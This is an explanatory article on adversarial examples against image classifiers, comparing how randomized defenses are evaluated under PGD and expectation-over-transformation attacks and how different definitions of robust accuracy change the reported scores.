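# Partial breaks and randomized defenses: judging attacks that lower robust accuracy without reducing it to zero

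## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and randomized defenses

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier return the wrong label. In a typical case from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a standard network correctly labels a photograph of a king penguin, but labels it "chihuahua" after the researchers add a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defenses against such inputs, and other researchers test those defenses by attacking them. Some attacks leave a defense with no correct labels. When an attack leaves some labels correct, or the defense behaves randomly, the test result is an estimate that someone has to judge.

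The attacker's changes must be limited, because an attacker free to redraw the picture could replace the penguin with a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which an altered input x′ is a valid adversarial example if its distance from the original x is at most some small number ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. For images, distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. Each photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Papers that rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1 write the same limit as 0.031. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not respect such a limit, but they think a classifier that fails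 under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

White-box access means the attacker knows everything about the classifier and its defense, including the network's weights. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the method is public and only a key stays secret. If a defense uses random numbers, the attacker knows how it generates them but not which ones will come up on the next query. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh random numbers as a fair secret because the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by querying. An attacker could extract a single random vector that the defender adds to every output, by subtracting the expected output from the observed one, so such a vector would not be a fair secret.

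Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit. For a classifier f and n test images x with true labels y,

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i].$$

The term in brackets is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so an image counts only if every permitted alteration of it gets the right label.

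To look for an alteration that fails, most evaluators start from projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. It works on the loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true label. The attack begins at a random point within the limit. It computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss, moves every pixel value a small fixed step α in that direction, and pulls back any value that has strayed outside the limit. Then it repeats:

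$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right),$$

where Π is the pulling back. Doing this once, with one large step, is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so the image has up to 17^3,072 permitted alterations. PGD tests a few dozen of them. If it finds one that the classifier gets wrong, the image is not robust, but if it finds none, the image may be robust or PGD may have missed one. The share of images that the classifier still gets right under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

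Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images they attacked with PGD during training, a method known as adversarial training. They then tested that same network against several attacks at a limit of 8 brightness levels.

| Attack on the same network | Share still correct |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |
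| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| One gradient step on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the network itself | 45.8% |

An evaluator who stopped at the second row would have reported that the classifier was nearly invulnerable. Every figure in the table is a correct upper bound on robust accuracy, but the higher ones are not much use.

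The attack alone cannot show how far the last row lies above the true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the gap is small. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better, but acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) independently examined nine recently published defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and could not undercut the claim for this one. Only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs usually require a network designed for the purpose and cover only the specific inputs checked.

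### A complete break that anyone can rerun

Most classifiers are deterministic, meaning they always give the same input the same label. Thermometer encoding, a deterministic defense that Athalye and colleagues attacked, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no usable gradient. The defense's designers devised an attack to get around this, and it left 50% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth function for the encoding when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%.

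A result like that needs no statistics. The attackers save the altered images, and a skeptic can compare them with the originals to confirm that no pixel value moved too far, then run them through the network to confirm that it misclassifies each one. The skeptic does not have to trust or even understand the attack. Anyone with the same weights and code can repeat the check and get the same result, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues press defenders to release both. Attackers also have a lighter burden of proof, because a single working method refutes a defender's argument that none exists.

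### Two ways to lose that certainty

A stronger version of thermometer encoding added adversarial training. Its designers claimed 80% robust accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 30%. Anyone who reruns the model on the saved images will see it misclassify 70 of every 100, so the 80% claim is wrong. The attack failed on the other 30, and rerunning those images only reproduces the failure. They may have no adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, or a better search might find some. The original evaluation also failed to find adversarial examples for 80% of the images, and the later attack found them for most of those.

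When a defense draws fresh random numbers on every query, rerunning a saved image may not reproduce the earlier result. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a deterministic classifier is right about a given image either 0% or 100% of the time, while a randomized one is right with some probability in between. Suppose a saved image gets the wrong label on 6 of 10 queries. If the true chance of error is 60%, a second batch of ten queries will show exactly six errors only about one time in four. Ten queries also give only a rough estimate of the chance of error, because an image that the defense gets wrong just 40% of the time will show six or more errors in about one batch in six. Whether the image counts as broken depends on which of several definitions of robust accuracy the evaluator uses.

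### The main kinds of randomized defense

Random resizing and padding is among the simplest randomized defenses. Xie and colleagues scale each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and place it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, which allows 12,528 patterns. The network needs no retraining, and its accuracy on ordinary images falls by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

A second approach randomizes the inside of the network by dropping activations, the numbers that its units pass from layer to layer. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes a defense that is more likely to keep large activations than small ones, and that scales up the ones it keeps so that each activation retains its original value on average. Other designs drop activations regardless of size or add random noise before each convolutional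 layer, as *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports.

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combine many individually weak image transforms. For every query, the defense applies a random subset of them in random order and with random settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists the transforms, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and changes of color space.

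A defender can randomize over an ensemble by training several networks and picking one at random for each query. The attacker may know all the networks but cannot know which one the defender will pick. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* proposes random switching, a closely related defense.

Some defenses add random noise to the picture and then clean it with a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise. The added noise is meant to obscure the attacker's small pattern, so that the model removes both.

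Randomized smoothing (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the majority label. It can decline to answer when the vote is close. It also uses the vote to compute a certificate, a guarantee that no alteration within a certain distance would change the label, subject to the error in estimating the vote from a finite number of copies.

### What the designers hoped for

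Xie and colleagues reasoned that a many-step attack fits one exact network so closely that slightly shifting or rescaling the image should make it fail. In their first experiment, an attack that reduced a standard network's accuracy to 0% left it at 96.9% once they added random layers, but the attacker did not know the layers were there. Carlini and colleagues regard withstanding such an attacker as a bare minimum and no evidence of strength. Against an attacker who did know, Xie and colleagues argued that nobody could fool all 12,528 random patterns at once and that a search that tried might never converge. Their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the average over random patterns and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an image as broken only if the defense mislabeled it in all ten trials. They did not need to defeat each pattern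 separately, because an alteration that works on a moderate sample of patterns tends to work on the rest.

Dhillon and colleagues made a more principled argument from game theory. They treat defense as a zero-sum game in which the attacker picks an alteration and the defender picks a network. In such games, the best strategy for both sides is generally random. For example, suppose a defender has two networks, and one alteration of an image fools only the first, another fools only the second, and none fools both. The attacker can always beat a defender who sticks to one network, but a defender who chooses by coin toss classifies the image correctly half the time, provided the attacker gets only one try.

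Choosing between the two networks by coin flip gives no protection if one alteration fools both. The game theory is sound, but it can't be used to determine whether such an alteration exists for a real defense. The evidence on activation pruning was discouraging, as Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% at the usual CIFAR-10 limit by averaging gradients over ten draws per step. Dhillon and colleagues themselves describe a tradeoff in their pruning defense. Dropping many activations lowers clean accuracy, while dropping few leaves the network behaving almost like the original, so it gains nothing from randomness.

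The barrage is based on the assumption that no single small change to a picture can survive so many different combinations of transforms. Raff and colleagues reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work under attack. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) counts the barrage among the few defenses that had kept their robustness against tailored attacks. But *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that the original evaluation only approximated the gradients of the transforms, which may have made the attack weak. Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and randomness makes it harder to notice when that bound is too high.

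Randomized smoothing also needs random noise for its certificate, because the defense samples noise to estimate how the classifier behaves across the whole neighborhood of an input. When Lucas and colleagues used the same noise on every query, the certificate no longer held, but robust accuracy measured under PGD was practically unchanged once the vote included about five copies, so in practice the protection seems to come from the voting. Fixing the noise also made almost no difference to a defense that cleans images with an energy-based model, another kind of generative model. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but rotating among just three fixed patterns restored it to 88%. Lucas and colleagues credit most of DiffPure's robustness to the cleaning step. Alternating three patterns may also have been enough to disrupt the attack,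 in which case the 88% reflects PGD's limitations as much as the defense's robustness.

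## Decide which robust accuracy to measure

Lucas and colleagues measured two different quantities when they scored DiffPure at 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. With fresh noise, the attacker has to find an alteration that works on random numbers that haven't been drawn yet, whereas the attack on the fixed pattern runs on exactly the noise that the defense will use. An evaluator can measure at least four such quantities on one randomized defense, and they can differ by more than 90 percentage points on the same images.

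### Four definitions

Let r be one draw, meaning one realization of the defense's random numbers, and let f(x′; r) be the label that the defense then gives to the input x′. For test image i with true label y, the probability that a single fresh draw labels x′ correctly is

$$p_i(x')=\Pr_r\left[f(x';r)=y_i\right].$$

Let B be the set of permitted alterations of the image. Single-draw robust accuracy is the average of p when the attacker has made it as small as possible on every image:

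$$R_{\text{single}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in B_i}\ p_i(x').$$

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023) uses the same definition, written as an error rate, and describes it as the classifier's long-term average performance. For a deterministic classifier, p is always 0 or 1, so the formula reduces to ordinary robust accuracy.

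Some defenses make m draws for each input and return the most common label. If v(x′) is the probability that this vote comes out right, vote robust accuracy is

$$R_{\text{vote}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in B_i}\ v_{i,m}(x').$$

With two classes and many draws, v is close to 1 when p is above one half and close to 0 when p is below it. With more classes, the vote also depends on how the remaining draws are split among the wrong labels. A true label with 40% of the draws wins if two wrong labels have 30% each, but loses if one wrong label has the other 60%.

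An attacker who can submit an image k times, and needs only one error, faces k independent draws. The defense survives all of them with probability p^k, so k-attempt robust accuracy is

$$R_{k}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in B_i}\ p_i(x')^{k}.$$

The alteration that minimizes p also minimizes p^k. An attacker who has found it gains nothing by switching to a different alteration between attempts.

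Finally, the attacker may know the draw in advance, because the defender fixed the random seed or because the seed leaked. This attacker can choose a different alteration for every draw, and the defense's accuracy is

$$R_{\text{known}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \mathbb{E}_r\left[\min_{x'\in B_i}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x';r)=y_i\right]\right].$$

This formula differs from the single-draw formula only in the order of two operations. The attacker picks the worst alteration for each draw before the results are averaged, rather than picking the single alteration that is worst on average over draws.

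### Why the known-draw figure can never be the higher one

Take one image and any altered version x′ of it. Whatever the draw r turns out to be, an attacker who knows r does at least as well as one who submits x′ blindly, because x′ is among the options:

$$\min_{z\in B_i}\mathbf{1}\left[f(z;r)=y_i\right]\ \le\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x';r)=y_i\right].$$

Averaging over r turns the left side into the known-draw accuracy for this image and the right side into p(x′). The inequality holds for every x′, including the one with the lowest p, so known-draw accuracy is at most single-draw accuracy. The k-attempt accuracy is also at most the single-draw accuracy, because p^k ≤ p.

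Known-draw accuracy can be higher or lower than k-attempt accuracy. Suppose one alteration fools 10% of draws and the other 90% have no adversarial examples. Known-draw and single-draw accuracy are then both 90%, but accuracy over ten attempts is 35%.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also derived the exact difference between known-draw and single-draw accuracy. For each image, they take the share of draws that the attacker could fool one at a time and subtract the largest share that any single alteration fools together. They call this the matching penny gap, after a two-player coin game in which each player tries to be unpredictable. Single-draw accuracy equals known-draw accuracy plus the average gap. If every alteration that fools one draw fools all the vulnerable ones, the gap is zero and keeping the draw secret doesn't help the defender.

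### A defense that is right half the time

A numerical version of the earlier coin toss between two networks shows how much these figures can differ. Suppose the input is the number 0, and the attacker may move it by at most 1 in either direction. Classifier A is wrong on values above 0.8, classifier B is wrong on values below −0.8, and both are right everywhere else.

An attacker who knows the result of the coin toss always succeeds, by moving the input to 0.9 against A and to −0.9 against B, so known-draw accuracy is 0%. An attacker who does not know the result must choose one direction and can fool only one of A and B. The lowest p that any attack can achieve is therefore one half, which makes single-draw accuracy exactly 50%.

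An evaluator who finds that half the images survive may therefore have found the true optimum, but a weak attack on a defense with no real robustness could also leave accuracy at 50%. It helps to run the known-draw attack as well. If accuracy on a group of images falls to 0% when the attacker knows the draw and stays near 50% when the attacker does not, the evaluator knows how large the matching penny gap would have to be for 50% to be the true optimum, and can look for alterations that fool both classifiers at once.

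In the toy case, the gradient at 0 points up for A and down for B, so an attack that averages the two may not move at all. The measured robust accuracy would then be 100%, when the true value is 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that averaged-gradient attacks can fail this way on linear classifiers, returning an alteration that fools neither member even though separate alterations would each fool one.

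With three classifiers, each vulnerable only to its own alteration, all four quantities differ. Known-draw accuracy is 0%. Single-draw accuracy is 67%, because each alteration fools only one classifier in three. A 51-draw vote is right about 99% of the time, and the defense has a 2% chance of withstanding ten attempts. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an infinite family of linear classifiers in which the attacker can fool each one, but no single alteration fools two of them, so choosing at random raises accuracy from 0% to 100%.

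### When randomization helps

Researchers agree that such configurations are possible, but have disagreed about how often a defender can do better with randomness than with the best deterministic classifier. Two theorems on this question seem at first to contradict each other.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture outperforms it. They start with one classifier, work out the optimal attack on it, find the classifier that does best against that attack, and choose between the two at random. In their illustration, an attacker can flip eight points against an ordinary classifier and seven after adversarial training. When a coin toss decides between the ordinary classifier and the second one, six of the original eight attacks work only half the time, and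 so do three new ones, for an average of 6.5 flipped points. The proof covers two classes and an attacker who is penalized either for each input altered or for the distance moved.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, with two classes, every randomized classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust. Both theorems can be true because this one assumes that the attacker faces no penalty for altering an input, as the standard benchmarks do.

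Let h(x′) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "1", and consider the deterministic rules that answer "1" whenever h(x′) is above some threshold t. Take an image whose true label is 0, and suppose the attacker can raise h to at most 0.3. The randomized classifier then errs 30% of the time. A threshold rule errs only if its t is below 0.3, which is true of 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same holds for images labeled 1. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic rules err as often as the randomized classifier, so the best of them must be at least as good.

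A threshold of one half is a majority vote, though the best threshold may be different. In a two-class problem, a defender who can estimate h accurately could therefore switch from single draws to a thresholded vote without losing robust accuracy. The vote would also be safer against a persistent attacker.

The argument fails with three or more classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite a small example in which the best randomized classifier is strictly more robust than every deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to many classes and concludes that randomization can be crucial there. CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark, has ten classes, so theory alone does not rule out a benefit on it. That benefit would exist only under attack, because randomness is never needed to minimize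 the error on unaltered inputs, according to *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021).

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives an exact condition for when randomizing between two specific classifiers helps. On some images, the attacker can fool each classifier separately but can't fool both with the same alteration. Randomizing helps if and only if the share of such images is larger than the difference between the two classifiers' error rates under attack, and choosing between them with a fair coin is then best. For example, if the classifiers err on 50% and 55% of attacked images, more than 5% of images must be of this kind. If 15% are, a fair coin gives an error rate of (50 + 55 − 15)/2 = 45%, five points lower than the better classifier's.

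### What happened with real networks

Pinot and colleagues built a two-network defense based on their theorem. They trained the first network adversarially and the second on images that fool the first. On CIFAR-10, they measured 55% robust accuracy under an averaged-gradient attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

When Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the defense with a small network called ResNet-20, the averaged attack again made it look good, with 61.10% accuracy against 45.66% for the first network alone. But PGD fooled the first network on 54.34% of images, and the defense chose that network about nine times in ten. An attacker who ignored the second network and submitted the same perturbed images would therefore succeed at least 0.9 × 54.34 = 48.9% of the time, so single-draw accuracy could not be above about 51%. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack works through the networks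 one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the expected accuracy. It reduced the defense's accuracy to 40.71%, lower than that of the first network alone, which the mixture was supposed to improve on.

Any evaluator of a randomized ensemble can check its reported robust accuracy in minutes by attacking each member alone, scoring the resulting images against the whole ensemble, and comparing the lowest score with the reported figure. If the reported figure is higher, the attack behind it failed.

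A second case shows how easily an evaluator can mistake a weak attack for a matching penny gap. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each stayed about 87% accurate on images altered to fool one of the others, but its accuracy collapsed on images altered to fool it. These results make the networks look almost like the three-classifier toy case, where single-draw accuracy is 67%. However, the averaged attack reduced the networks' single-draw accuracy to 43.36%, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack reduced it to 14.88%. Alterations that fooled several networks existed, even though those designed for one network rarely fooled another.

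Randomization has produced real but modest gains so far. In their later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five ResNet-20 networks specifically for random selection and measured 47.35% robust accuracy, against 41.99% for a single adversarially trained network. Five networks trained separately, with no attempt to make them complementary, reached 45.77%. These figures are upper bounds from the attack that had broken the earlier defense, and a stronger attack might shrink the difference. The clearer advantage was reduced computation. A random choice among four networks scored 46.44%, while a conventional ensemble that runs all four scored 46.34% and needed four times the computation per image.

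### One probability, very different scores

The choice of quantity matters even when everyone agrees on p. The table gives the chance that a defense with two classes handles one attacked image correctly. The last two columns apply to a defense that makes one fresh draw per submission.

| p for the attacked image | One draw | 51-draw vote | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 93% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
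| 0.90 | 90% | over 99.99% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99% | over 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

An attack that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6 on every image reduces robust accuracy by 30 points when measured on one draw, which is a substantial partial break. Under the vote, the same attack reduces it by seven points. Over ten attempts, the defense has already lost most of its accuracy at p = 0.9.

If each submission triggers a new vote, voting slows a persistent attacker but doesn't stop them. At p = 0.6, a 51-draw vote is right 93% of the time, but the chance that ten such votes are all right is about 47%.

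A published single-draw accuracy is not enough to calculate k-attempt accuracy, which also depends on how p varies between images. The evaluator therefore has to record p for each image. For example, a single-draw accuracy of 90% could mean that nine images in ten are always classified correctly and the tenth never is, in which case accuracy after 100 attempts is still 90%. It could also mean that every image has p = 0.9, in which case accuracy after 100 attempts is close to zero.

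Some published results use a rule that is much more lenient toward the defense. Athalye and colleagues, for example, counted an attack on random resizing as successful only if the defense misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Under that rule, an image with p = 0.1, which the defense gets wrong nine times in ten, still has a 65% chance of counting as robust. Their 0.0% robust accuracy was convincing partly because the rule favored the defense so much. A robust accuracy of 65% under the same rule could have come from a defense that hardly works.

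### Submitting the same image again and again

Lucas and colleagues argue that attackers who can retry are common enough that evaluators should plan for them. They call the effect of retrying the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. The attacker needs only the label returned after each submission, not gradients or knowledge of the model.

They tested the idea on randomized smoothing. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they ran 100,000 noisy copies through the underlying network and recorded the labels. They then shuffled the labels into groups of n and took the most common label in each group as one prediction of the defense. With n = 100, the setting in the original smoothing paper, this gave 1,000 predictions per image, enough to estimate p closely. They raised p to the power N to get the chance of surviving N submissions. For comparison, they built a deterministic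 version that uses the same noise for every prediction, so each image is either always classified correctly or always misclassified.

The randomized version's accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose, and it fell below the deterministic version's at every vote size tested, including 100 copies. The deterministic version's accuracy stayed constant because resubmitting an image gives the same answer. Larger votes slowed the decline. The remaining losses presumably come from images on which the vote is so close that the result can vary between attempts even with 100 copies.

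The flat line holds only for one exact image. If an image has p = 0.9, fixing the noise gives a 90% chance that it is always classified correctly and a 10% chance that it is always misclassified. Lucas and colleagues state that surviving N random attempts is never more likely than a correct answer from the fixed version, but this is true only on average over the choice of noise. An attacker who may submit many different images, or the same image with one pixel slightly changed, also gets new chances against the fixed version, although the answers for nearly identical images will tend to agree.

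A fixed seed also turns the problem into the known-draw case, because a white-box attacker can read the seed. Fixing the seed barely affected smoothing but lowered DiffPure's score, though alternating between just two patterns brought it back up to 83%. Given the ordering above, even a perfect attack could produce such a gap, so DiffPure's lower score doesn't necessarily mean the 88% was inflated. The defender has to weigh the accuracy lost to retries against the accuracy lost to a known draw. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general method for removing the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input while keeping their performance, which would avoid this tradeoff if the method holds up under strong attacks.

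### Clean images fail under the same rule

A good reply to the argument from repeated submission is that counting any mistake as a failure lowers measured accuracy even without an attack. If a defense labels an ordinary photograph correctly 99% of the time, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 submissions. Reporting "37% robust accuracy after 100 attempts" beside "99% clean accuracy" therefore suggests that the attacker caused a 62-point loss, when the whole difference comes from the counting rule.

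The smoothing experiment is open to this objection. Lucas and colleagues describe adding noise to the test images themselves and mention no optimized alteration at that stage, so as far as their description goes, their "robust accuracy" is clean accuracy under repeated submission. The decline is real, but it measures the defense's inconsistency and provides little evidence about its resistance to adversarial examples. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) make a related complaint in *Stochastic Security* and would score only the averaged classifier, so that chance errors do not count as successful attacks.

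The remedy is to apply the same rule to both figures. Suppose p is 0.99 on clean images and 0.98 on attacked ones. The scores are then 99% and 98% on one draw, but 37% and 13% over 100 attempts. The attacker's alteration accounts for the drop from 37% to 13%, and the randomness accounts for the rest. Unreliability on clean inputs still matters in practice, because a spammer succeeds even if the message that gets through on the fortieth try is unaltered.

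### Matching the quantity to the deployment

Single-draw accuracy suits a system that makes one decision per input and where a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker, such as a passport gate that calls a guard after one mismatch. It also suits a defender who cares about the average over a large stream of inputs, such as a platform estimating what fraction of altered uploads will pass when each arrives once.

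Vote accuracy is the right measure only if the deployed system takes the vote. If a defender publishes accuracy for a 51-draw vote but then runs one draw per input to save computation, the published figure does not describe the deployed system. The evaluation should use the same number of draws as the deployed system.

The k-attempt figure is the relevant one for upload filters, malware scanners and other services where attackers can retry easily and anonymously and need only one success. A language model that samples a new reply to each request also belongs in this group. The evaluator should set k to the real limit on submissions, or assume a large k if there is no limit. Storing the first answer to each exact image and reusing it limits attackers only weakly, because they can change one brightness value to trigger a new draw.

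Known-draw accuracy applies when the seed is fixed, published or predictable. It is also worth measuring for a defense that draws fresh numbers, because it gives a floor for the true single-draw accuracy if the known-draw attack is close to optimal. With an imperfect attack, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on that floor.

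## Average the attack over the randomness

To measure single-draw robust accuracy, an evaluator has to find the alteration of each image with the lowest p, the chance that one fresh draw gives the right label. Each step of plain PGD instead follows the gradient for a single draw of the defense's random numbers, and a direction that raises the loss on that draw may lower it on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces that gradient with an average over several draws.

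### From one draw to the average

The attacker would like to lower p itself, but p is an average of labels that are either right or wrong, and a label gives no gradient to follow. As in ordinary PGD, the attacker raises the loss instead. If L(x′, y; r) is the loss on draw r, the EOT objective is the expected loss,

$$\max_{x'\in B_i}\ J(x'),\qquad J(x')=\mathbb{E}_r\left[L(x',y;r)\right].$$

PGD needs the gradient of J. Suppose the defense has M equally likely draws. J is then a sum of M losses divided by M, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

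$$\nabla J(x')=\nabla\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{r=1}^{M}L(x',y;r)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{r=1}^{M}\nabla L(x',y;r)=\mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla L(x',y;r)\right].$$

The gradient and the average can also be exchanged for continuous random numbers if the loss is reasonably smooth and the probability of each draw does not depend on the image. Activation pruning violates the second condition because it is more likely to keep large activations, and the image determines which ones are large. The averaged gradient ignores that dependence, but the attack on pruning still succeeded.

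Few attackers can afford to compute the whole average, so they estimate it from N draws:

$$\hat g_N=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L(x',y;r_j).$$

The estimate is right on average, and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The full attack, PGD with EOT, runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the limit.
2. Draw N new sets of random numbers in the same way as the defense does.
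3. Run the current image through the defense once with each set and compute the gradient of each loss with respect to the image.
4. Average the N gradients.
5. Move every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of its average.
6. Pull back any value that has left the limit or the valid brightness range.
7. Repeat from step 2 with new random numbers until T steps are complete, then save the image.

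Averaging the gradient over N random draws at each of T steps takes T × N gradient computations. With 100 steps and 20 draws per step, the attack needs 2,000, compared with 100 for plain PGD.

### A turtle that looks like a rifle

EOT was first used to make physical objects that fool a classifier, where the randomness came from how the object was photographed rather than from a defender. An ordinary adversarial image often stops working once someone prints it and photographs it from a new angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) treated angle, distance, lighting and camera noise as random draws and optimized the average over them. They designed a surface pattern for a turtle by averaging over 40 simulated views per step. Rendering was slow, so they reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next.

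They then 3D-printed the turtle and took 100 photographs of it. The classifier labeled 82 of them as a rifle, gave 16 another wrong label and labeled two as a turtle. The attack succeeded less often with a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. The classifier labeled 59 photographs of it as an espresso, gave 31 another wrong label and labeled ten correctly. It labeled ordinary printed versions of both objects correctly every time.

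Athalye and colleagues also noticed that an image generally needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of transformations. Surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling requires more alteration than surviving rotation alone. They could accept this because they penalized visible changes without imposing a hard limit. An attacker on CIFAR-10 must stay within 8/255, so a defense with enough randomness could, in principle, keep some accuracy even against a perfect attack.

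### The randomized defenses of 2018

When Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference, they used EOT on the ones that relied on random numbers.

| Defense | Accuracy under the designers' strongest attack | Accuracy under EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Random image transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | single-step attack only | 0% |

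The designers of random resizing had also attacked several patterns at once, but they used the same small set throughout. Athalye and colleagues found that the resulting images were overfitted to that set. Drawing new patterns at every step was enough to remove the remaining 32.8% robust accuracy.

The second row comes from Guo and colleagues, who proposed several transformations, including random cropping and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones. They had failed to break their own defense with full knowledge of the network, and they attributed this to the attacker not knowing the random numbers. EOT alone defeated the cropping. Quilting has no usable gradient, so defeating it also required the substitution described below.

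Dhillon and colleagues tested activation pruning with a single gradient step. The many-step attack, which averaged over ten random draws, reduced accuracy to 9% at about half the usual perturbation limit. At the full limit, accuracy was below 10% even under a rule that favored the defense by counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

### How many draws a step needs

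PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so the attack depends on how often that sign is right. For example, if the true average gradient for one pixel value is 0.1 and the gradient varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1, the average of N draws has a standard deviation of 1/√N. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the sign of that average is right with probability Φ(0.1√N), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

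| Draws per step | Chance that the sign is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 30 | 71% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 300 | 96% |

According to Hill and colleagues, evaluators typically use about 10 to 30 draws. With that many draws, an attack moves a pixel value this noisy in the wrong direction about a third of the time. Hill and colleagues argue that attackers should use enough draws to approximate the averaged classifier accurately before declaring success.

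A step can still help when many of its signs are wrong. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were this noisy, a single draw would move about 1,658 of them the right way and 1,414 the wrong way. The ratio of average to noise varies between defenses and between pixels, so no fixed number of draws is enough for all of them. An evaluator can estimate the ratio by computing gradients for one image on 100 draws and checking how often each draw's sign agrees with the average.

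### Many steps can replace many draws

Suppose the attacker can compute 100 gradients. Averaging them all for a single step gives the right sign 84% of the time for the pixel value above. If the attacker instead takes 100 steps with one draw each, the errors partly cancel. The value ends up moved in the right direction about 76% of the time and exactly where it started another 6% of the time. This is only slightly worse than one large average, and it lets the attacker recompute the gradient as the image changes.

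But the steps have to be small. With a step size one quarter of the limit, the value reaches the edge after four net steps in one direction. Further steps that way have no effect, so only the most recent draws matter. If the average gradient stays at 0.1, the value is on the right side of its starting point only 62% of the time, no matter how long the attack runs. With a step size one fortieth of the limit, that share eventually exceeds 99%, but the value needs about 500 steps to drift to the edge.

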